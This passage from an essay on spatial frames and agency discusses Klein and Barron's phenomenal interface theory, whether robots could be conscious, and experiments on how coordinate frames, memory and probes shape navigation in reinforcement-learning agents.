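An animal cannot do this in separate stages, because it has to correct for its own movement to interpret what it sees, and it has to relate a flower's position to its hunger and to what its wings can do to value the flower. The transformation has to put all of this into a common framework, which is why Klein and Barron call it an *interface*. The framework does not have to be a map, and each animal largely learns its own. This makes Cruse and Schilling's objection less pressing, since the theory no longer depends on insects having a unified model of their surroundings.

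They call the interface *phenomenal* because its structure resembles that of experience. By Poincaré's argument, correcting for self-motion gives the animal a space with an origin, and so a *de hinc* representation of the world, "from here". The value vectors make things in that space attractive or repellent to this particular animal in its present state. In *Studying the whole of consciousness*, an essay for a general audience, Klein and Barron (2025) add that none of this requires a map with a "you are here" pin. They put more emphasis on conflict in that essay. An animal can be hungry and thirsty at once but has only one body to act with, and they suggest that this may be why consciousness evolved.

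This account goes further than Evans and Burge in connecting the egocentric frame with action and need, because it specifies what the connection has to compute. It starts from the assumption, mentioned in the previous section, that the computation produces experience, and does not prove it. Klein and Barron treat the structural resemblance as a sign that they have described the relevant brain activity correctly. Someone who rejects the assumption can still accept the rest as a theory of how animals decide what to do.

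### Do their reasons exclude robots?

Klein and Barron say that room-cleaning robots are unlikely to have a phenomenal interface. We can describe such a robot as moving, locating itself and mapping its world, but they consider this description too abstract to matter. Their test is whether the robot solves these problems in a way that resembles π.

Klein and Barron's theory gives a more specific reason to exclude the vacuum cleaners now on sale. A vacuum that returns to its dock whenever its battery runs low has a fixed order of priorities, with charging before cleaning, so it never has to compare the two. Klein and Barron say that very simple organisms may manage with such an order. They exclude *C. elegans* on related grounds, because its drives run in parallel and inhibit each other, with no common framework for weighing them. This reason would not apply to every possible vacuum, since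 an engineer could program one to make nonlinear trade-offs between battery, dirt, noise and the risk of getting stuck.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large trained network, is a harder case. Klein and Barron acknowledge that it is closely related to what a phenomenal interface does. They doubt that current systems qualify, because they are "mostly feedforward", meaning signals pass from input to output without looping back. Biological interfaces are recurrent and, Klein and Barron think, much more efficient.

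The argument from architecture is weak for navigation agents because many of them are recurrent, including the robot of Yang and colleagues. If the lack of loops were the main obstacle to experience, engineers would have removed it years ago. The argument from efficiency is also weak. A wasteful process may be a poor product of evolution, but its wastefulness does not show whether it involves experience.

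The structure of the reward is a better reason for doubt. Most reinforcement-learning agents still learn from a single number. If the designers of a delivery robot subtract a penalty for collisions from a bonus for speed, they have settled the trade-off before training begins. The agent then does not need a separate value for each, and does not face the problem that π is supposed to solve. But reinforcement learning does not require a single number. Researchers have developed multi-objective reinforcement learning for many years, and Klein and Barron cite surveys of it. Someone could combine it with a recurrent network, an egocentric camera, a battery and a motor that overheats.

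If that robot learned to balance its needs as flexibly as a bee, the only remaining ground for excluding it would be Klein and Barron's requirement that a system solve the problem "in the right way". Their case against machines depends on this requirement, which they support with *realizer functionalism*. A simpler functionalism would count anything that does the job of a phenomenal interface as conscious. Realizer functionalism uses the description of that job to find the process that does it in animals, and attributes consciousness to that process. Similarly, petrol engines and electric motors both turn wheels, but someone who wanted to understand combustion would have to look at the mechanism that turns them.

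As Klein and Barron say themselves, nobody knows what π is, so nobody can check a robot against it. Their description of π must also be abstract enough to cover blind people, other mammals and insects, whose brains have very different circuits. They expect the right description to be in terms of information processing, and according to the essay, a chip could in theory perform the computation. The more abstract the description, the harder it is to exclude a well-designed robot. They accept that whether any artificial system has a phenomenal interface is an open, empirical question. This is the right conclusion to draw from their theory, and it is more cautious than their remarks about particular machines.

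Part of "the right way" might be testable already. They claim that an animal with a phenomenal interface can take on a new sense organ or limb without solving the whole problem again. We could fit a trained robot with a new kind of sensor, such as a microphone, and measure how much retraining it needed before sounds affected all its choices. We could also run down its battery and see whether everything relevant to charging changed in value together, including places it had visited only for other reasons. A robot that had to relearn each response separately would lack a common framework. One that passed would resemble an insect in a respect that is important in the theory, though critics such as Cruse and Schilling would still ask why we should think it felt anything.

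The essay gives a further reason for doubting that large language models are conscious. They have no bodies to maintain, and so no needs that could conflict. This reason is independent of the one about feedforward architecture, which the essay repeats, and it does not apply so easily to a robot with a battery and a motor to protect. To exclude that robot, we would have to say that running out of charge is not the relevant kind of need, perhaps because it can be reversed, unlike a bee's death.

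### Embodiment as an indicator

In the report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derive fourteen "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. They consider an AI system a stronger candidate for consciousness the more of these properties it has. One of them is embodiment, which requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use this model in perception or control.

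This definition depends on the relation between moving and sensing, not on where a frame's origin is or what the body is made of. The security camera on the wall fails because nothing it does changes its view. The basic vacuum also fails because its single rule does not model how its wheels change what its range finder reads. A fly that cancels the visual effect of its own turn passes, and so does a robot whose engineers wrote the same correction by hand. Yang and colleagues' robot would pass if its network uses the effects of its own movement to align old and new views. Its success at navigation suggests that it may, but we would need to examine the network to be sure.

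A related indicator, agency, involves learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially where the system responds flexibly to competing goals. An agent with both indicators would meet much of what phenomenal interface theory requires. But neither indicator requires value vectors or a common framework, and the report does not present either as sufficient for consciousness.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which Klein co-authored and describes in *New Work* (2025), is a successor to the report. It too draws several indicators from cognitive science, because researchers do not agree on a theory, and it discusses how to weigh the indicators against each other. Under this approach, a robot's ability to model its own movement can count as some evidence of consciousness, even if we never find out whether the robot has a phenomenal interface. On Klein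 and Barron's theory, this ability counts only as part of a larger process that nobody has yet specified.

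## Training experiments that change the agent's frame

Experimenters can easily change an artificial agent's spatial frame to see how it affects performance, which they cannot do with a bee. They train the same network twice on the same task, with the same rewards, and change only the coordinates in which it receives positions or issues commands. They can also put the origin on something other than the agent, to test whether agent-centred coordinates help because they are centred on the agent or for some other reason.

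### Anchor-relative inputs in Atari games

Derstroff and colleagues worked with agents that receive a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity, instead of an image. The positions are usually in screen coordinates, measured from a corner. In the game *Asterix*, the player runs along platforms and collects cauldrons. A cauldron five pixels to the player's right has different screen coordinates on every platform, so the agent has to learn to go right separately on each one.

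Their alternative expresses every object's position and velocity in the anchor's frame, using a fixed calculation that runs before the network receives anything. The invariance theorem holds because a shift of the whole scene by some amount b cancels out:

(p + b) − (p_anchor + b) = p − p_anchor

Rotating the whole scene also leaves the agent's inputs unchanged, because the anchor's heading turns by the same angle. Given the same inputs, the agent chooses each action with the same probability, so a shift cannot change its behaviour. For a rotation, the program must also convert the chosen action back to the world frame if the actions are compass directions.

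Derstroff and colleagues trained each agent five times on each of 13 Atari games and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. They averaged only the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers. Replacing exact screen coordinates with anchor-relative inputs raised the score of a transformer, a network that can compare every object on the list with every other, from 0.54 to 1.10. The same change raised the score of a simpler network, which takes in all the objects as one long row of numbers, from 0.62 to 0.77. An agent that learned from pixels, without a list of objects, scored 0.69, which was higher than either network scored with screen coordinates.

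A few games account for much of the transformer's gain. In *Asterix*, its average score rose from about 10,800 to about 213,500. In *Pong*, it fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because the agent needs the paddle's position on the screen, which the anchor-relative inputs leave out.

The researchers then shifted the picture within the screen, which they had never done in training. The transformer lost 50% of its performance with absolute coordinates and about 1% with anchor-relative ones, while the pixel agent lost 88%. The shift did not change the anchor-relative agent's inputs, so only chance could make its scores differ, and the 1% result is mainly a check on the theorem.

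Their tests on modified games are more informative, because the theorem doesn't cover changes to the game. On these games, the transformer lost 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones. When the researchers hid the opponent in *Pong*, the absolute version's score dropped from 18 to −20, while the relative version's stayed at about 14. However, the pixel agent lost only 7% across the modified games, so relative coordinates are not the only way to get this robustness.

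The Atari figures had no heading in these experiments, so the results cover only shifts. *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) includes a small test of rotation with a simulated robot arm. The objects stayed in place, but the coordinate system in which the policy received their positions turned by 0, 45 or 90 degrees. A policy that used absolute coordinates succeeded in 4, 0 and 0 out of ten trials, respectively. One that used positions relative to the gripper succeeded in 7 out of ten at every angle. As before, geometry guarantees that the second policy's inputs stay constant, and all the trials began from starting positions used in training.

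### Moving the origin to other objects

In most of the Atari games the anchor was the player's own figure, so they cannot show whether the origin had to be the agent. Derstroff and colleagues designed a game called *Tag* to find out. The player steers around a square arena, ten units on each side, and tries to get within one unit of a target that tends to steer away. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type, and two landmarks stay still. The objects have headings, so the anchor-relative inputs involve rotation as well as shifting. This is how many catches the trained agents made in 500 steps:

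| Anchor | Transformer | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The theorem does not explain the benefit of player-centred coordinates, because landmark-centred coordinates have exactly the same invariance and were no better than absolute ones. The theorem is about moving the whole scene, landmarks included, and in *Tag* the arena and the landmarks never move. Instead, the agent repeatedly meets the same arrangement of player and target in different parts of the arena. If the target is two units ahead of the player, its player-centred coordinates are (2,0) wherever the player is, but its landmark-centred coordinates are different each time. With landmark-centred coordinates, the agent therefore has to learn the same response many times, as it did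 in *Asterix*.

A distractor is a worse origin still. Whenever it turns, the coordinates of everything else swing round, including those of the landmarks.

The target works as an anchor because the player's position relative to the target also has the same coordinates everywhere. But the agent steers the player, so the network needs an extra step to choose a turn. Suppose the player is three units behind the target and faces the target's left. The network must combine the player's position with its heading to work out that the player should turn right. In player-centred coordinates, the target is simply at (0,−3), three units to the right. The transformer handled the extra step almost perfectly. The simpler network made less than half as many catches as it did with the player as anchor, and its results varied widely between training runs. So putting the origin on the agent still helped, at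 least for a network that was worse at combining information about different objects.

In table football, Derstroff and colleagues trained five transformers with ball-centred coordinates and five with absolute ones in a simulation, then played every member of one group against every member of the other. The transformers with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals. This is strong evidence that ball-centred coordinates are better than absolute ones for this learner. The researchers did not centre coordinates on anything else, so the result does not show that the ball is a better origin than, for example, the goalkeeper.

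They recommend choosing the object whose relations to the rest of the scene matter most to the agent's decisions, meaning the one that the agent's actions "most directly act upon or through". The *Tag* results support this advice. The benefit seems to come from placing the origin at a decision-relevant object, which need not be the agent. The agent still helps to determine which frame is useful, because relevance depends on its goals and on what it can control. For example, the ball is a good origin for a player who is trying to score, but it would be a poor one for a robot that had to oil the rods.

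An origin may also be unnecessary. A network could receive the displacement between every pair of objects, which would give it the same invariance to shifts without favouring any object. Derstroff and colleagues discuss such designs but did not test one. They took exact object positions directly from the software and used their knowledge of each game to choose every anchor by hand, so no agent had to discover which object to measure from.

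### Earlier experiments with agent-centred views

The idea that an agent's viewpoint affects what it learns dates back to at least 2019. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) studied when agents can follow instructions they have never received before. The agents learned to pick up ten objects by name and to put three of them on a bed. They were then tested on instructions to put the other seven on the bed.

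The agent succeeded on 40% of the new instructions when it saw its world as a fixed grid from above. It succeeded on 60% when the picture scrolled to keep the agent in the middle, although it took longer to learn the original tasks. In a three-dimensional room seen from a first-person viewpoint, it succeeded on 63%. These are averages over only five agents per condition, but the gains over the fixed view were statistically significant.

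The scrolling picture also hid parts of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember more. Hill and colleagues therefore tried a scrolling picture large enough to keep the whole room in view, and the agent scored 64%. They concluded that the agent benefits from always appearing at the same place in the image, and that this place probably doesn't need to be the centre. If so, an agent that always appeared in the bottom left corner should do just as well.

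Some of the advantage of a first-person view may come from seeing the same objects from many sides, rather than from the frame itself. In another of their experiments, the task was to recognise new combinations of colour and shape, such as a red hat. An agent that could move around got all of them right, while a nearly identical network that judged from single still images got 80%.

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues separated the agent-centred view into three changes to the picture, which they applied in various combinations: centring it on the player's figure, rotating it so that the figure always faced up, and cropping it to the figure's surroundings. They point out that none of these produces a first-person view, because the agent still sees its own figure from above.

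Different changes helped in different games. In a simplified version of *Zelda*, the key and the door were always to the left of the starting point in training and to the right in the test. Agents with the ordinary view won no test games. Centring raised the win rate to 3.8%, and rotation raised it to 70.5%. In *Solarfox*, where the player must avoid the edges and bullets, centring raised the success rate from 49% to 86%, while rotation alone reduced it to 1.5%. In the full version of *Zelda*, agents did best with all three changes, but won only 22% of the new levels.

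Ye and colleagues also found that some agents had memorised that they should go left, and used the rotated drawing of their own figure to work out which way left was in the original frame. Changing the input frame evidently does not guarantee that the network stops using the old one. The researchers replaced the drawing with a plain square to prevent this. The game engine supplied the figure's location, so no agent had to find itself on the screen.

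### Matching what a robot sees to what it does

Robot arms often work with a camera some distance away, while their commands are usually in a frame fixed to the robot's base. In *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) took a model that turns an image and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it to give its commands either in the base's frame or in the camera's. A fixed calculation converts the camera-frame commands back to the base's frame for the motors. On fifteen tasks with a real arm, using the camera's frame raised the success rate from 58% to 68%. With a camera in a position new to the model, it raised the rate from 41.3% to 54%.

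The better origin was the camera, which is outside the robot's body and which the robot neither moves nor tries to reach. Decision-relevance in the sense of Derstroff and colleagues does not explain this. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) offers a different explanation. When the image and the command are in different frames, the network has to learn how the frames are related, and that relation changes every time someone moves the camera. Putting both in the camera's frame keeps the relation the same. For example, when the cup appears to the left of the gripper, the gripper should move left in the picture, wherever the camera is.

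*Observer-Actor* (2025) reports a similar advantage for commands in the camera's frame, with 6 successes out of 10 on a mug task and 4 out of 10 on a hammer task. When the commands were in the robot's frame and the model received the camera's pose as an extra input, it succeeded once with the mug and never with the hammer. The paper also warns that, with camera-frame commands, if the training viewpoints are too similar, the movements look almost the same from every camera and the model may learn to ignore the image.

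Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*. They compared two ways of labelling each patch of a camera image with its position. The usual label is the patch's row and column in the image, and the alternative is the three-dimensional position, relative to the robot's base, of whatever the patch shows. With randomly placed cameras, the robot-centred labels raised the average score on three simulated tasks from 44.1 to 63.5.

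But the gripper's position and planned movements were in the robot's frame too. Nakura and colleagues removed the mismatch between seeing and acting by converting what the robot sees into the frame in which it acts, whereas Zhang and colleagues converted the actions instead. Nakura and colleagues also found that supplying the camera's pose directly, without relabelling the patches, gave an average of only 43.4 on these tasks. They argue that a policy needs to know where the things it sees are relative to the robot, not where the camera is.

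### Judging what another agent can see

The clearest mismatch is in a study of perspective taking that appeared in two versions with apparently contradictory conclusions. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) bases its task on experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate ape and a dominant ape share a grid with one piece of food, and each sees everything except what is behind it. Only the subordinate ape learns. It gains 1,000 points for taking food that the dominant ape cannot see and loses 1,000 for taking food that the dominant ape can see.

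In the first version, the subordinate learned the task much better from allocentric input (a map with fixed axes) than from egocentric input. The egocentric agents failed in the hardest setting, where the food and the dominant could each appear in many places. Labash and colleagues suggested that an animal may need to convert what it senses into allocentric coordinates before it can take another's perspective.

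However, all the agents in this version moved up, down, left or right on the map. The published version, *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), added agents that moved forward, backward, left or right relative to their own heading. Egocentric vision with egocentric movement was now the best of the four combinations. These agents took the food in 93% of the cases where they should have and left it alone in 99% of the cases where they should not. Agents that used the map for both vision and movement scored 78% and 96%, close to the 75% and 90% in the first version. The agents with egocentric vision and map directions still did very badly, taking the food in only 33% of the cases where it was safe.

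The early result therefore held only for the combination the researchers had tested. An ape that sees food ahead and can choose "forward" has an easy decision. If it must choose between north, south, east and west, it also has to know which way it is facing, which its egocentric input does not include. It could in principle keep track, since it always starts facing east, but most of these agents evidently did not learn to.

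The published version also partly supports the original idea, because allocentric input was better when the researchers removed movement from the task and trained networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food. Networks with allocentric input were more than 90% accurate after four passes through the training examples, while those with egocentric input reached only about 83% after twenty. This makes sense because the answer depends only on the dominant and the food. A given arrangement of the two looks the same on a map wherever the subordinate is standing, but its egocentric coordinates change with the subordinate's starting position.

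The *Tag* experiment suggests that anchoring the frame on the dominant might work better than either of these, because the network would then only have to check whether the food was behind the origin. Labash and colleagues did not try this. If it worked, the most useful frame for judging what another agent sees would be centred on that agent, even though walking to the food would still be easiest in a frame centred on the walker.

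Different frames work best in different studies because the tasks differ. A frame helps when situations that call for the same response have the same coordinates in it, and when the network can express its response in that frame. It hurts performance when it leaves out something the task requires, such as the ape's heading or, perhaps, the height of a paddle in *Pong*. The size of these effects also depends on the learner, as the two networks in *Tag* showed.

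Labash and colleagues do not claim that their agents reconstructed the dominant agent's view. The agents had thousands of episodes to learn which combinations of positions and headings led to punishment, whereas chimpanzees and children pass comparable tests without training on them.

### What a gain in performance can show

If an agent does better with one frame than with another, the better frame makes something the task requires easier for that kind of network to learn. This helps explain why engineers so often use egocentric frames, and perhaps why animals do. A body that moves by turning and stepping forward takes commands in its own frame, so it is efficient for its visual input to use that frame too.

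But the gain is not evidence that the agent has a point of view. In *Tag* and table football, the experimenters' code converted the coordinates before the network received them, and the same procedure worked with the target or the ball at the origin. If better performance showed that an agent had a point of view at its frame's origin, the football agent would have the ball's point of view. The target-centred agent in *Tag* resembles Strawson's subject, whose sight depends on more than one body, because its frame is centred on the target but it steers the player. We cannot tell from its 20.7 catches whether it has the player's perspective, the target's, or none at all.

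Evans's condition that perception must be connected to behaviour does not support the inference, because positions guide what the agent does in both a decision-relevant frame and an absolute one. In *Pong*, the transformer that received screen coordinates used them to move its paddle, and it scored higher than the one that received paddle-centred coordinates. Both agents' perception was connected to their behaviour, so the difference between their scores cannot measure that connection.

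A poor result with egocentric inputs, or a good one with allocentric inputs, does not show that an agent lacks a perspective. A network that receives a map and its own pose may learn to compute internally what is ahead of it. The ape that used a map for both vision and movement usually took the food when it was safe to do so. It may have calculated the food's direction from its own position, or it may have learned a separate response for each arrangement on the map. We would have to examine its internal activity to find out which.

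## What navigation agents turn out to represent

Researchers can record all of an artificial agent's internal activity, and have done so for many navigation agents. Some that received only egocentric input, such as a forward-facing view, still carried information about where they were on a floor plan.

### Path integration and probes

Path integration is the process of tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If an agent with heading φ travels by d, measured in its own frame, and then turns by Δφ, it updates its position and heading as follows:

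p_agent,new = p_agent + R(φ)d

φ_new = φ + Δφ

If a robot starts at (0,0) facing east, drives three metres, turns left by 90 degrees and drives four metres, it can add up these movements to work out that it is at (3,4). It can then drive the five metres straight home, although it has never taken that route. If it registers the turn as 85 degrees, its position estimate will be about 35 centimetres off after the second drive, and the wrong heading will distort its estimate of every later movement. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* notes that such errors make path integration alone better suited to short journeys. The movements are egocentric, but the resulting position is allocentric because it is expressed in a frame that is set by the starting pose and stays fixed as the robot moves.

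To test whether a network carries such a result, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts the agent's position from the network's internal activity. They run the agent through many episodes and record this activity at each step, along with the true position from the simulator. They then train the probe on these recordings while keeping the agent's network fixed. If the probe also succeeds in new episodes, the activity contains information about position. As in the camera tests proposed earlier, a probe of an untrained network serves as a control.

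Muryy, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, probed the network of an agent that received its current view and a picture of the view it had to reach. They could recover the agent's location, but the network's activity was organised mainly by the goal and the camera's direction. A probe can therefore recover location even when location is only a minor part of what a network represents.

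### Grid-like units and the designer's targets

The best-known search for spatial codes in artificial agents was inspired by *grid cells*, nerve cells in mammals that each fire at many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. *Place cells*, in a neighbouring part of the brain, typically fire at one place or a few. Although a single grid cell cannot specify a position, groups of cells with different spacings can. In a corridor, for example, spacings of three and four metres would give the seven-metre mark the code (1,3), its remainders after division by three and four. No other whole-metre mark in the first twelve metres has that code. A goal at ten metres has the code (1,2). Subtracting the first code from the second, and counting −1 as 3 on the four-metre scale, gives (0,3), the code for three metres, which is the distance from the seven-metre mark to the goal.

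In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received its own velocities and learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of wandering, its average error was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units had a grid-like pattern of activity.

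They then connected a network of this kind to a policy that learned to find a hidden goal. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system stored the layer's activity there as a "goal code", which the policy received along with the layer's current activity. When the researchers substituted the code for another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code hurt performance more than silencing other units. The substitution is stronger evidence that the policy used the code, because it changed the agent's destination in a predictable way.

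There is less support for the suggestion that grid patterns arise naturally from path integration. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track position to within ten centimetres, but few developed even one grid-like unit. Grids appeared only when the simulated place cells in the training targets had a ring of suppressed activity around each peak, which real place cells do not have. When the researchers made the simulated cells more realistic by giving them several peaks of varying sizes, the networks still tracked position but the grids disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that designers had in effect built the grid pattern into the targets.

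Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the long dispute that followed. They mention concerns that the units of Banino and colleagues were no more grid-like than smoothed noise, but argue that networks do form grids when they must path-integrate, distinguish many positions, and keep their activity low and nonnegative. Grid cells with the same spacing have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts. A step north therefore passes activity from a given cell to the same neighbour wherever the animal is, which makes path integration easy.

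A network with grid units may not depend on them. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a path-integrating network and found that it depended on units whose activity formed bands across the floor, but not on its grid units. According to Dorrell and Whittington, such networks split the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones, which the band-like units solve. Animals seem to be different, since disrupting their grid cells impairs path integration. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a model that path-integrates without grid cells.

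Designers can also supply a grid code. In *EDEN*, Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn camera and motion data into idealised grid patterns, which they passed to a policy. In one simulator, this agent learned to get round a wall to its goal, while an agent given its plain x and y coordinates never reached it. Both inputs specify a position, so the advantage probably came from the format, as it did with the coordinate frames in the previous section.

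### Agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network without place-cell targets. They rewarded it for getting closer to a goal and reaching it in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It received its own position and heading and the goal's position, all relative to its starting pose, but no information about walls. The simulator added up the agent's movements, so the agent did not have to path-integrate.

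The researchers tested the agent in houses it had never entered. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the attempt fails. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 62.5%.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
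|---|---|---|
| Blind, with memory | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Blind, without memory | Almost 0% | Not given |
| Simple wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| With a depth camera, trained on more houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls. It had no collision sensor, but it could detect a collision when a forward command moved it less than usual. A linear probe identified collisions from the agent's memory with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy from only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. The agent's performance improved as its memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand, in which it travelled 89 metres on average.

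The shortcut test follows a 1970s experiment in which experimenters carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent travel through a house from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the same start. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but it had never been in that house. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

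A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same route. Second agents given the trained agent's memory did better than both, by 13 percentage points in efficiency and 4 in success. The memory was equally useful for the return journey, whereas a stored list of turns would not have been. On routes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, so it sometimes crossed floor the first agent had never visited.

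The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained agent's, so training made the memory more informative about the layout. The plans were still rough, and they partly reflected what the decoding network had learned about houses in general. If the agent had followed one wall, the plan often showed another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

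What the agent stored depended on its task. Probes were worse at recovering its past positions on detours, which helps explain why the second agent skipped the detours. When the researchers trained an agent in one house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes and failed every test in a new house.

The evidence for maps was weaker in an agent with a depth camera. Its memory gave slightly worse plans than an untrained agent's by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better ones by another measure (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember where it is, and Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent learns to build a map only when the task has no easier solution.

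### How memory and exploration shape a map

An agent that navigates by sight can still develop a spatial code if its memory and input suit one. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an actor-critic agent to find an invisible reward in a maze of similar-looking walls. One of the agent's outputs chose its actions and another estimated future reward. The agent reduced its first-person view to 16 signals that were rarely active, and a fixed chain of units passed each signal along for dozens of steps. Many units came to respond only in particular parts of the maze, as place cells do, although the agent never received its position.

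The researchers then scrambled the output connections of 32 units in a later layer. Scrambling the units that carried the least information about location changed nothing, but scrambling those that carried the most reduced success by 4.9% and lengthened the average journey from 1,065 frames to 2,794. This suggests that the policy relied on the spatial units, though they may have had more influence on the output for other reasons. An agent with a standard recurrent memory and richer visual input reached the reward slightly more often, and its units showed no such localised responses, so an agent can navigate well without place-like units.

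In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same and varied how the agent behaved while it learned. In a branching maze with 127 locations, the agent learned to predict its next location and the chance of a reward. At any step it could switch from exploring to heading for where it expected the reward. The more it explored, the more closely its internal states matched the layout of the maze. It reached the reward fastest when it mostly explored but occasionally headed for the reward.

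The researchers also trained the network on the paths of thirsty mice, and the paths of the more exploratory mice produced better-organised internal states. These states belong to the network, so they are not evidence about the mice's brains. The agent received its location as an input, so the study shows how experience organises a map but not how an agent works out its location from a first-person view.

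### Decoding a position, using it, and being on the map

These experiments support three claims to different degrees. The weakest is that we can decode an agent's position from its internal activity. A stronger claim is that the policy uses this information, and the strongest is that the agent represents itself as located on the map. Successful decoding establishes only the weakest claim, since a network may not use the information it contains. Schøyen and colleagues, for example, found grid units that their network didn't use.

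Showing that an agent uses a representation requires intervening on it. Silencing or scrambling units shows only that they matter, because damage to almost any important part of a network makes an agent wander. It is more informative to change the activity so that it represents a different position, and to predict the result. Suppose a robot at (2,2), with coordinates in metres, is heading for a goal at (5,2). We change its internal estimate of its own position to (1,2) and leave its sensors alone. If it steers by this estimate and nothing corrects it, it will drive four metres instead of three and stop one metre beyond the goal. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. Banino and colleagues did an experiment of this kind when they substituted the goal code, although they changed the agent's goal rather than its estimate of its own position.

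The shortcut test comes close to this, because a different memory led to a different route. A stricter version would give the second agent a memory formed in a mirror image of the house. If the agent treats that memory as a map, it should steer around walls that exist only in the mirrored house.

Evans required a thinker to be able to place herself on a map. Using a position to navigate does not show that an agent meets this requirement, because a robot can steer by a position without representing whose position it is. The transplanted memory helped a second agent because both agents measured position from the same starting pose, and it might help any similar agent that received its own position in those coordinates. The memory is like the accident report, which an insurer can use as well as the pedestrian who wrote it.

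To test the strongest claim, we would need an agent whose internal map includes itself and others like it. A warehouse robot, for example, might store estimates of its own position and a neighbouring robot's in the same format. If we shifted the estimate of its own position by a metre, its routes to every goal should change, as should its predictions of what it will see next and when it will meet the neighbour. If we instead shifted the estimate of the neighbour's position, only its responses to the neighbour should change. If we swapped the two estimates, it should plan its routes from the neighbour's position.

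A robot that passed the test would treat one entry on its map as its own. But unit 7 could also pass if its engineers had connected the entry "unit 7" to its motors and predictions, so passing would not settle the dispute between Prosser and his opponents about whether this counts as representing oneself. None of these studies ran such a test, and most of their agents were alone in their environments, so there were no other agents they could confuse with themselves.

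### A viewpoint without a frame

All three claims are based on the assumption that we should look for a map or a set of coordinates, which the vision scientist Andrew Glennerster doubts. In *Understanding 3D vision as a policy network* (2022), he suggests that 3D vision is something like a large set of reflexes, which he writes as a policy, π(a|s,g). The action a depends on the sensory input s and the current goal g. The goal is necessary because the same view of a kettle calls for different actions before and after it boils. Glennerster questions the common view that the brain converts what the eye receives into coordinates centred on the head, then the body, then the world. He points out that this conversion would have to change with every movement of the observer and with the distance of every object, and says that nobody has proposed a detailed way for neurons to do it for a whole scene.

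Glennerster's simplest case is a baby who can move its eyes but not travel. With five objects to look at, there are 5 × 4 = 20 eye movements from one object to another. Once the baby has learned all 20, Glennerster counts this set of responses as an egocentric representation of direction, although it contains no list of coordinates.

Glennerster extends the idea to location. When a hiker walks a hundred metres, the angles between distant mountains hardly change, so the same eye movements still shift the hiker's gaze from one mountain to another, but the angles between nearby trees change a great deal. The mountains therefore give the hiker a rough location and the trees refine it, much as a postal address narrows from a town to a house. Glennerster acknowledges that current reinforcement-learning agents do not organise space this way.

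An agent like this would have a viewpoint in the geometric sense, and it would respond to things as being to the left or right of where it is looking. It might still lack a frame, meaning one system in which everything it sees has a place. Suppose a lamp is 30 degrees to the left of a door, and a cup is another 20 degrees to the left of the lamp. We train an agent to look from the door to the lamp and, separately, from the lamp to the cup. An agent that places all three in one frame could then look from the door straight to the cup, 50 degrees to the left, without further training, while an agent with only a list of responses would have to learn this movement separately.

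If the agent failed, it would be like Split, whose senses could exchange information in pairs without sharing a space. If it succeeded, we could describe it with coordinates, but that would not show that the network contained any. Muryy and colleagues found that the activity of their image-matching agent could be enough to estimate the midpoint between two familiar locations, even though its designers had given it no coordinate frame.

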